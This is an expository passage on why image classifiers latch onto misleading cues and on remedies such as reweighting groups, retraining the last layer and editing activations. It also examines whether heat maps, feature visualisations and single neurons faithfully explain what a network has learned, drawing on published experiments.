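A network that has learned to use the difference therefore receives evidence for the wrong label when the tint changes. The roughly 20 greenish training photos were too few to prevent this, but the failure shrank when Nagarajan and colleagues made 10% of the training photos greenish.

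### The preference for simple cues

Nagarajan and colleagues made the reliable cue as easy to learn as the misleading one. In real photos, a classifier can compute brightness with a single sum, but it needs several layers to compute the shape of an ear. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the cues differ in this way. They measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the labels needs when the classifier uses only that cue.

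In one experiment, researchers placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photo to form a single image. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. They then shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Shuffling the photos barely changed the networks' accuracy, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and two other designs all relied on the digit and not the vehicle, even though InceptionV1 reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle photos alone.

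The tendency to use simple cues persisted even when the simple cue was less accurate. On artificial data, Shah and colleagues combined a simple cue that could give 95% accuracy with several complex cues that could each give 100%. Small networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on new examples. When trained without the simple cue, they learned the complex cues and scored 100%. Adversarial training and averaging several networks did not make them use the complex cues.

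These data sets exaggerate the contrast between cues, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds widely. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) reports a consistent result for cats and dogs. The researchers brightened every dog photo and darkened every cat photo, then trained a network on the altered photos. It classified altered test photos perfectly but scored 43.2% on untouched ones, worse than guessing. The network had apparently learned nothing useful from the whiskers and muzzles still present in the training photos.

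The network in the earlier experiment with bright dogs and dark cats did better, probably because it started with features learned from ImageNet, which were almost as easy to use as brightness.

### How one cue starves another

Tachet des Combes and colleagues named the mechanism gradient starvation. Each photo's contribution to the slope for a weight is multiplied by the gap between the predicted probability and the label, so a photo that the network already classifies correctly and confidently adds almost nothing to further learning. In the two-number example, the photos with the usual background add 0.475 to the shape weight in the first step. They add only 0.01 in the second, because the background has already raised their probability of the correct label to 0.99.

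In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues proved, for a simplified network with two linked cues, that strengthening one cue weakens the network's final response to the other. They proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) × score²

The penalty makes extreme confidence expensive, so photos that one cue already explains continue to contribute to the learning of others.

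Spectral decoupling was tested on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which a network has to tell blond hair from dark. Only 0.85% of the training photos show blond men, so being male is a misleading cue for dark hair. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on blond men. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and lowered the average by three points. It did not require labels identifying which photos showed men, though this version had four settings to tune.

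The penalty, spectral decoupling, reduces reliance on a misleading cue but doesn't remove it. In a test with coloured digits, the colour usually agreed with the label in the training data and usually contradicted it in the test data. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, with 75% the best possible. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the test data, so the improvement may be overstated. On coloured images with no digit, the networks trained with and without the penalty both still followed the colour and scored 9.4%. The network trained with the penalty had also learned the digit's shape, and was less confident about colour. On the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, the penalty left accuracy at about 95% and made the predicted labels considerably harder to flip with small changes to the pixels.

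### Giving the exceptions more weight

When someone has recorded the cue for each photo, a program can sort the photos into groups, such as cats indoors, cats outdoors, dogs indoors and dogs outdoors. The simplest remedy is to draw training photos from every group equally often. In the two-number example, y times the background then averages zero, so the background weight stays at zero.

Equal sampling removes the statistical skew but not the geometric one, since repeating a photo adds no new condition. For geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues suggest making the exceptions artificially harder. In the curled-up cat example, this could mean requiring the photos with the wrong background to score 5 instead of 1. The shortest solution is then w = 5 and v = 0.

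Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead trained networks to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

minimise the largest of the groups' average losses

Their program keeps a weight for each group and raises it faster when the group's loss is high. Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, three have a loss of 0.24 and the fourth has a loss of 1.54. After one update for each group with a step size of 1, the fourth group's weight is 0.55. The program multiplies each photo's gradient by its group's weight, so the network learns mostly from the group it handles worst.

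At first this hardly helped on CelebA. The network had enough parameters to fit every training photo, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce. The network correctly labeled 41.1% of the blond men in the test set with both the new method and ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented a perfect fit, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by stopping training early. The network now made some training errors, and the method could keep them from being concentrated in one group. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the worst group was 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty.

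The table shows their results after further tuning. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Groups sampled equally | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
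| Worst group's loss minimised | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from equal sampling. Both methods lower average accuracy by a few points, as expected when a network stops using a cue that is usually right.

A network's own mistakes can be used in place of group labels. After one step in the two-number example, the misclassified photos are exactly those with the wrong background. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then gives the photos it misclassified more weight in a second run. Learning from Failure trains two networks at the same time, and gives more weight in the second to photos that are hard for the first to classify. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that Learning from Failure raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 64.9% to 79.1%. On a version of Waterbirds with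 no exceptions in the training photos, it raised that accuracy from 46.4% to only 61.5%.

### Retraining only the last layer

In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a remedy that needs less computation. An engineer trains the network in the ordinary way on data containing the misleading cue, then freezes everything except the final weighted sum and refits that sum on data balanced across the groups. In a comparison by Wang and Lu (2026) in *Inference Dynamics*, the method raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 75.8% to 89.8%, close to the 91.0% they got by training the whole network to minimise the worst group's loss.

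A new final sum can only reweight activations that the network already produces. If none of them had distinguished waterbirds from landbirds regardless of background, reweighting them could not have corrected the errors. The improvement suggests that the right features were already present but that ordinary training had given them too little weight.

This seems to contradict gradient starvation, in which the reliable feature never develops. The networks in this comparison probably had the reliable feature because they were first trained on ImageNet, which has many classes of bird. The network that Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained on brightened dogs may have had no such feature, in which case a new last layer would have helped little.

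A good score after retraining also doesn't mean that the rest of the network has stopped encoding the cue. *BiasFlow* (2026) makes this point about high worst-group accuracy in general. If someone later fits another final sum to the same activations using unbalanced photos, the classifier could start relying on the cue again.

Changing the scale of the activations can help even without balanced data. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening the activations before fitting the final sum raised worst-group accuracy on two image collections. Whitening rescales and mixes the inputs so that they all vary equally and none predicts another. In the two-number example, the first training step then gives the background no weight. In practice, whitening reduces reliance on simple cues in general, so it helps only if the misleading cue is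 a simple one.

### Removing the cue inside the network

Newer methods change the activations that carry the cue and leave the final weights as they are. Kim and colleagues, who found the graffiti feature behind "freight car" in a vision transformer, later removed such features for seven ImageNet classes. They traced the circuit for one photo per class, identified the spurious feature and replaced its activation with a typical value. In the kind of test that Neuhaus and colleagues used for hummingbirds and feeders, the network's score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ordinary photos fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all the training photos of a class scored 0.917. Removing one feature is quick, but a person has to recognise it as spurious.

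Wang and Lu found that the depth of the change matters. They ran a network on a photo and on a copy without the cue. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the copy, and measured how much of the cue's effect disappeared:

share removed = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score of the copy)

The replacement removed most of the effect in early layers. It removed little after a point typically about 60% of the way through the network, because information about the cue had spread to other positions. The method, Evidence Reset, therefore chooses a layer before that point for each photo, and a small added network fills in what the activations would have been without the cue.

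The table compares remedies by their accuracy on the worst group, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. UrbanCars has two misleading cues, the scene and an object that appears with the car.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | What it needs to know about the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 47.7% | Nothing |
| Just Train Twice | 88.2% | 65.0% | Nothing during training |
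| New last layer | 89.8% | 66.2% | The group of each photo in a balanced set |
| Worst group's loss minimised | 91.0% | 68.9% | The group of every training photo |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% | Its position in every photo, and training copies without it |

Evidence Reset scores highest but needs the most information, including an outline of the cue in each new photo it classifies. Simply erasing the cue from the photo gave 85.7% and 63.8%, perhaps because the erased area is unnatural input for the network.

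For a cat and dog classifier, someone would have to mark thousands of photos as indoors or outdoors, and those marks would not help with dog leads or the brightness of fur. The tinted photos are harder still, because a count of colours by label would have shown nothing wrong, so nobody would have had a reason to record the tint. Drawing bluish and greenish photos equally often would probably have prevented much of the failure.

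## Whether pictures and heat maps of a network's reasons can be trusted

The most effective remedies for a misleading cue work only if someone already knows what the cue is, and people usually look for such cues with attribution heat maps. The rival views also depend on such tools. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag with heat maps, and Olah and colleagues identified the dog-head neurons partly from feature visualisations, which are synthetic pictures. Researchers have since tested both tools by scrambling networks, planting cues and asking people to predict what a network will do. Some heat maps hardly changed when the network's weights were replaced with random numbers, and ordinary photos helped people make predictions more than synthetic pictures did.

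### Three kinds of heat map

The simplest attribution map is the pixel gradient. The program works backwards through the network, as in training, to find how steeply the score S for a label rises or falls with each pixel value x:

map = ∂S/∂x

A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a lot, but that pixel may not have contributed much to the score. In the three-activation example from the first section, the slopes are 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3 for every photo because they are the weights, while the contributions for the example photo were 1.6, −0.6 and 0.3. To estimate contributions, some methods multiply each slope by the pixel value (gradient × input). Integrated gradients does the same with slopes averaged along a path from a blank image to the photo.

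Grad-CAM works on the last layer of filters instead of the pixels. For each map of activations Aᵏ in that layer, it averages the slope of the score over all positions, which gives a weight αₖ. Then

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A position with activations of 3 and 1 gets 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A position with activations of 1 and 4 gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0. For the small textbook network, whose score is the mean of 49 local scores plus a bias, this calculation gives exactly what each position added to the score, with negative amounts set to zero. In a network with more layers after the last filters, the result is an approximation.

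Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced Grad-CAM, illustrated it with a photo of a dog and a cat together. The map for each label, "cat" or "dog", highlights the matching animal. This is persuasive because the photo and the network are the same both times and only the label differs. But the maps show only where the evidence is. If a map highlights the cat's head, the network could be detecting ears, fur or a faint pattern in the same pixels.

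LIME doesn't look inside the network at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that works with any classifier:

1. Divide the photo into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the photo, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the label.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts this probability from which patches are visible.
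5. Show the patches with the largest positive weights, up to ten of them.

The fourth step chooses the weights that minimise

sum over the copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for copy z, g(z) is the weighted sum's prediction, and π(z) is larger for copies more like the original.

In a made-up example, a photo has two patches, a cat's head and a sofa. A classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 with both visible, 0.6 with only the head, 0.5 with only the sofa and 0.2 with neither. The sum 0.2 + 0.4 × head + 0.3 × sofa fits all four cases, so the head gets a weight of 0.4 and the sofa 0.3. A second classifier might give 0.9 if at least one patch is visible and 0.2 if neither is. If all four cases count equally, the best fit gives each patch a weight of 0.35, although hiding just one of them doesn't change the probability. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge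 that no weighted sum may be faithful when a classifier behaves like this. Hiding patches also can't explain a classifier that labels photos "retro" because of a sepia tint.

### The husky and the wolf

LIME became known for an experiment with wolves and huskies, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. People often retell it as the story of a network that learned to detect snow by accident. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites it as showing that an Inception-V3 model relied on snow.

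"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Only a weighted sum was trained, using activations from the first pooling layer of an existing Inception network, close to the pixels. On 60 other photos, the classifier answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

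Graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten photos with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered again.

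| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since the number of students who mentioned snow more than doubled. But the same students took part in both rounds, so some of the increase could come from seeing the photos and answering the questions a second time. The task was also fairly easy, since both mistakes pointed to the background and twelve students suspected it from the ten answers alone. The experiment shows that trained people can recognise a conspicuous cue when someone asks them how a classifier works. It provides no evidence about what classifiers learn from ordinary collections of photos.

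### Heat maps of scrambled networks

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, from the final layer down to the first, and making new maps at each stage. A network with random weights can't tell a cat from a dog, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned in training.

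| Map | Effect of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Positive and negative areas changed, but the outline of the object remained |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed |

Guided backpropagation computes the pixel gradient but discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, which produces crisp images of the animal. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those images by the Grad-CAM map, so it has the same problem.

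Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained small networks until the networks had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had learned nothing that connects a kind of object with its label. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label.

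An outline can appear in a map without any training, even when the network only slides a single 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The slope for a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it have a positive sum. In an even area, such as a plain wall, this pattern doesn't change, so every pixel gets the same slope. The pattern changes at the edge of a cat's ear, so the ear shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random. With gradient × input, the photo itself also shows through, since a pixel with a value of 0 gets 0 in the map whatever its slope.

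Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which involves no training, produces pictures much like some heat maps. A person who already believes that ears matter could take the outline of an ear as confirmation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends the methods that failed, arguing that the result depends on the images used in the test. Its experiments used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the correct object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. The results may disagree partly because an ordinary test photo has a single object in the middle, which leaves few other places for a map to highlight.

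The reply weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't explain why the drawings survived scrambling. Passing the test is also weak evidence in a map's favour, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the scrambling test and reports that the maps from its own transformer changed greatly. It concludes that the marked regions are what the model really sees, which goes further than the test can support, because a map could change with every weight and still mark the wrong region.

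### Planted cues

A stricter test is to train a network on a known cue and check whether the map marks it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted dogs from the Oxford pet photos onto a bamboo forest and birds onto a sky. The network they trained on these images sorted empty forests from empty skies with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

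Most heat maps passed a test in which researchers compared the map for a picture of a dog in a forest with the map for the forest alone, ignoring the area the dog covered. On a scale where 1 means identical, 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

People made less use of the maps than these scores suggest. In the same study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at dog photos, the classifier's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The median rating for a sound classifier was 3 or 4, depending on the type of map, and for one that relied on a planted background it was 2 or 3. Most participants said the maps for the flawed classifier didn't mark the part of the image they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. They firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels,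 but mainly because they could see its answers were wrong.

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied the more realistic case in which nobody has told the user about the cue. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-ray images and dog photos. They also trained networks that did not use these cues and tested them on the same altered images. The table gives the results for dog breeds and the tag. Each score measures how closely the heat map matches an ideal map that marks only the tag.

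| Method | Network that uses the tag | Network that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The scores are nearly the same in both columns, so a bright tag in the map is weak evidence that the network uses it. The tag may stand out simply because it has sharp edges. The network did use the blurred background, but the maps showed it poorly.

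The study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rate dog-breed classifiers. Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Some saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a label depends on a concept the user supplies. Others saw the training photos that had most influenced the answer. The researchers warned one group about possible cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not recommended) to 5 (definitely recommended).

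| Explanation | Sound classifier, not warned | Sound classifier, warned | Flawed classifier, not warned | Flawed classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training photos | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who weren't warned didn't reject the flawed classifier, whichever tool they used, though the explanations made them more doubtful, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. Even among those who were warned, only the TCAV group rated it below the middle of the scale.

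This seems to conflict with the husky experiment, in which nearly all the students noticed the snow. But Ribeiro and colleagues asked how the classifier told the animals apart, which invites people to look for a cue, while Adebayo and colleagues asked whether to recommend a classifier. The students also all had training in machine learning, and they saw two mistakes that revealed the problem.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to the negative results with a different measure, which lets researchers compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown. It argues that some explanations may detect such cues. But even if an explanation contains the information, a person still has to notice it and recognise it as a problem.

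### Apples on the cats

In *Learned Visual Features to Textual Explanations*, Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2023) ran a planted-cue test on the Asirra photos. They added red apples to all the cat photos in the training set but none of the dog photos. In the test set, both cats and dogs had apples. Their tool, TExplain, describes a classifier's activations in words instead of marking regions of the image. A small network translates the activations into input for a language model, which writes 1,000 sentences about each photo, and the tool collects the most frequent words.

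"Apple" was a frequent word for the cats but not for the dogs, although the dogs in the test set had apples too. Taghanaki and colleagues take this as a sign that TExplain reports what the classifier has learned and not just what is in the photo, since the classifier had never seen a dog with an apple in training. But a classifier that has learned to treat apples as evidence for "cat" might well respond to the apple beside a dog, in which case TExplain missed that response. Checking whether the apples made the classifier label dogs as cats would help decide between these explanations.

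The experiment also doesn't show that TExplain would lead people to a cue they didn't already know about. The researchers had planted the apple, so they knew which word to look for. Someone who didn't know about the apple would have had to decide which of the frequent words mattered, and "bed" was frequent for both animals. Taghanaki and colleagues recommend further checks in case the words reflect the language model's own biases.

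Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land and water, provided more practical evidence. The researchers used TExplain to find training images where something other than the bird dominated the description, covered that part of each image and trained the classifier further. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 89.8% to 95.6%, compared with 91.7% when they covered random areas. The results varied considerably across the three runs, but the comparison with random covering suggests that the descriptions contained useful information.

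### Synthetic pictures and ordinary photos

Feature visualisation is meant to show what a neuron responds to, so a person who has seen the pictures should be able to predict which photos will activate the neuron. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw nine synthetic pictures made to activate a filter strongly and nine made to activate it as little as possible, then chose which of two new photos would activate it more. For comparison, they did the same task with real photos in place of the synthetic pictures, and with no examples.

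The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% of the time with real photos. They also answered almost four seconds faster on average with the photos. With no examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The synthetic pictures were therefore useful, but less so than real photos, which anyone can find by running a collection through the network.

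A second experiment with 23 people gave a similar result, and experts did no better than other participants. Filters that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had selected as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. This counts against the suspicion that published pictures are unusually good examples.

A defender could object that real photos have an unfair advantage because the test also uses real photos. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a network handles real photos. They add that they made the test as easy as they could by pairing a photo that activated the filter extremely strongly with one that activated it extremely weakly.

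Heat maps have also been compared with photos. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), people judged whether a classifier's labels for ImageNet and dog-breed photos were right, using one type of explanation. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary, heat maps were no more effective than the most similar training photos.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the prediction test to nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on between about a million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. With real photos as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored slightly worse than InceptionV1 from 2014.

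Synthetic pictures were less helpful than real photos for every network the researchers tried them on. They left out the transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make such pictures for them. Pictures from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were much more useful than those from the ordinary version, which supports the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that clearer pictures require a change in training.

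For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the test slightly harder by using photos about 1% of the way in from each end of the activation range, instead of the photos at the very ends. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic pictures and dropped sharply with real photos. Most photos activate a neuron far less than the top 1% do, so people who can name what a neuron responds to most strongly may still understand little of what it usually does. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 showed the same pattern.

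The test covers one unit at a time, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that superposition would make single units harder to interpret.

### Networks altered to give false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. They started with InceptionV1 and added a small classifier that tells photos from synthetic pictures, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. Its output E is 1 for a photo and 0 for a synthetic picture. They then combined E with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. In simplified form, the new unit computes

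A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number, say 1,000. For a photo with F = 8 and D = 3, the first term is ReLU(3 − 1,000) = 0 and the second is 8, so the unit responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so the second term disappears and the unit equals D. The program then climbs towards a picture of a doughnut, for a unit that ignores doughnuts in every photo.

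Geirhos and colleagues did this for all the units in the last layer and could give each one any picture they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Synthetic pictures activate units much more strongly than photos do, so in a ResNet-50 they added units that stay inactive for photos and switch on only at those extreme activations. This gave all 512 units in a layer nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

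Nobody is likely to build such a circuit into a cat and dog classifier, but it shows that a unit's picture can be completely unrelated to the unit's behaviour on photos. The researchers therefore checked an unaltered InceptionV1 for signs of the same mismatch. They made a picture for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by real photos. On their scale, 1 means the picture of a class is as similar to photos of that class as the photos are to one another, and 0 means it is no more similar than photos of different classes are.

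The score was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the low-scoring layers, a synthetic picture of a cat resembled real cats about as little as it resembled flowers or pizzas. Some difference is expected in the earliest layers, since synthetic pictures have unnatural colours and textures, but scores were also low in layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. The check used pictures made for whole classes, so it doesn't directly test the pictures that Olah and colleagues made for the dog-head neurons in the middle of the network.

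The researchers also proved that the method can't be guaranteed to work in general. Suppose that a unit's highest possible activation is 1, for one picture, and its lowest is 0, for another. Many different networks could share those two pictures and values and still give different activations for every photo in between. Any rule for predicting activations from the two pictures will, for at least one of these networks, do no better in the worst case than always guessing 0.5. But the 82% in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues shows that people can do better than guessing with real networks.

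The two sides agree more than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues call it useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. They advise researchers to combine it with other methods, as Olah's group did for the curve detectors. But they add that someone can also manipulate which real photos activate a unit most.

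### Predicting the answer to a changed photo

Helping people predict a classifier's answers is a harder test for an explanation than looking plausible. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), 1,150 online participants learned to make such predictions, some with heat maps and some without. One experiment used a classifier biased by husky and wolf photos like those of Ribeiro and colleagues. A person who only recognised the animal would predict badly, because the classifier was often wrong. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes another experiment from this work, with two families of leaves that people couldn't tell apart by shape, so they had to use details such as the veins. People given heat maps that carried no information predicted worse than people given no explanation.

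Predicting a network's output on ordinary photos can't show which feature it uses when the candidates nearly always occur together, as dogs' heads and snouts do. An experimenter has to alter the feature the network is thought to use, for example by covering the snout, and predict the result before running the network.

Adebayo and colleagues used a test of this type to make sure that their flawed classifiers really relied on the planted cue. They took images without the cue that the classifier had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue and computed

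spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class / images tested

If adding a sofa to 200 correctly labelled dogs turned 30 of them into "cats", the score would be 0.15. A classifier counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85 and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue. The score counts only changed labels, so it misses a sofa that lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.6. Recording the probabilities too would catch this.

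The same approach can show whether a classifier relies on shape or fur when a heat map can't. Suppose a heat map for a cat photo highlights the head. An experimenter could replace the muzzle and ears with ones shaped like a dog's but covered in the cat's fur. The probability of "cat" should fall sharply if the classifier relies on the shape of these parts, but hardly change if it relies on fur. Editing can leave seams or other traces that affect the network, so the experimenter also needs a control, such as replacing the same area with another cat's muzzle and ears.

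Removing one cue at a time can give a false result when a classifier can rely on either of two cues. In the second LIME example, the probability of "cat" stayed at 0.9 when only the head or only the sofa was hidden, and fell to 0.2 when both were. An experimenter who hid just one of them would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored it.

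## Whether single neurons are the right unit of explanation

To predict how a classifier will respond to a changed photo, researchers need a guess about what it detects, and they often form one by studying its neurons one at a time. This works poorly for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Networks can also stay accurate when training discourages neurons that favour one class. Many researchers now study fixed combinations of neurons instead, called directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that even a direction is often too small a unit, and that a feature can occupy a region with several dimensions.

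### Cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. They rejected the idea that this one detects some subtle property that cats and cars share, because its feature visualisations contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

Suppose a cat and dog classifier gives this neuron a weight of 0.5 in favour of "cat". A cat's face that raises the activation to 4 adds 2 to the "cat" score, but so does a car parked behind a dog if it raises the activation equally. Other neurons may cancel the car's contribution, but this weight alone doesn't show whether they do. Connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, a single weight covers 25 possible relationships.

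Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tested whether a hidden shared property could explain a neuron of this kind. They chose one in AlexNet that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection leading to the neuron contributed to its response. They then made two pruned copies, one keeping only the connections that mattered most for terriers and the other only those that mattered most for cylinders. If one property explained both responses, the copy pruned for terriers should have kept responding to cylinders. Instead, each copy lost its response to the other kind of photo first. The two copies used much the same first-layer filters but different connections after that. When they split the photos into two random mixtures instead, the copies pruned for each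 mixture behaved alike.

They found this neuron by searching for neurons whose most strongly activating photos fall into separate groups, and they used a version of AlexNet trained to rely on few connections. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated features can share a neuron, but not how often they do.

### Three features in two neurons

A car detector in the middle of InceptionV1 suggests why neurons become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. It responds to wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, instead of keeping a pure car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they think it frees neurons for more important uses.

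A small model shows how it can work. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives its two equations:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here f lists how strongly each feature is present, x holds the activations of the neurons, and f′ is the network's attempt to recover the features from those activations. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Take three features and two neurons, and point the three directions 120 degrees apart:

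cat = (1, 0)

dog = (−0.5, 0.87)

car = (−0.5, −0.87)

For a photo of a cat, the neurons' activations are 1 and 0. To recover the features, the network multiplies these activations by each direction in turn and adds up the products, which gives 1 for the cat, −0.5 for the dog and −0.5 for the car. ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, so only the cat remains. (The bias b is zero here, and the two storage neurons have no ReLU of their own.)

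| In the photo | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat recovered | Dog recovered | Car recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cat, dog and car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each feature is recovered perfectly when it is present alone. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Neither neuron has a single meaning. For example, a value of −0.5 on the first could indicate a dog or a car.

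The arrangement is worthwhile only if the features seldom occur together. If each one appears independently in 5% of photos, about 10% of the photos with a cat also contain a dog or a car. If each appears in half of all photos, the figure is 75%. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found the same pattern in trained networks. When features were usually present, a small network with two hidden dimensions stored the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The paper also reported preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples.

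Real layers have far more room than this. In a layer of 512 neurons, only 512 directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but vastly more can be close to it. For two directions picked at random in such a layer, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04, compared with −0.5 in the example (0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction). A few features present at once would therefore interfere only slightly.

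### Training without cat neurons

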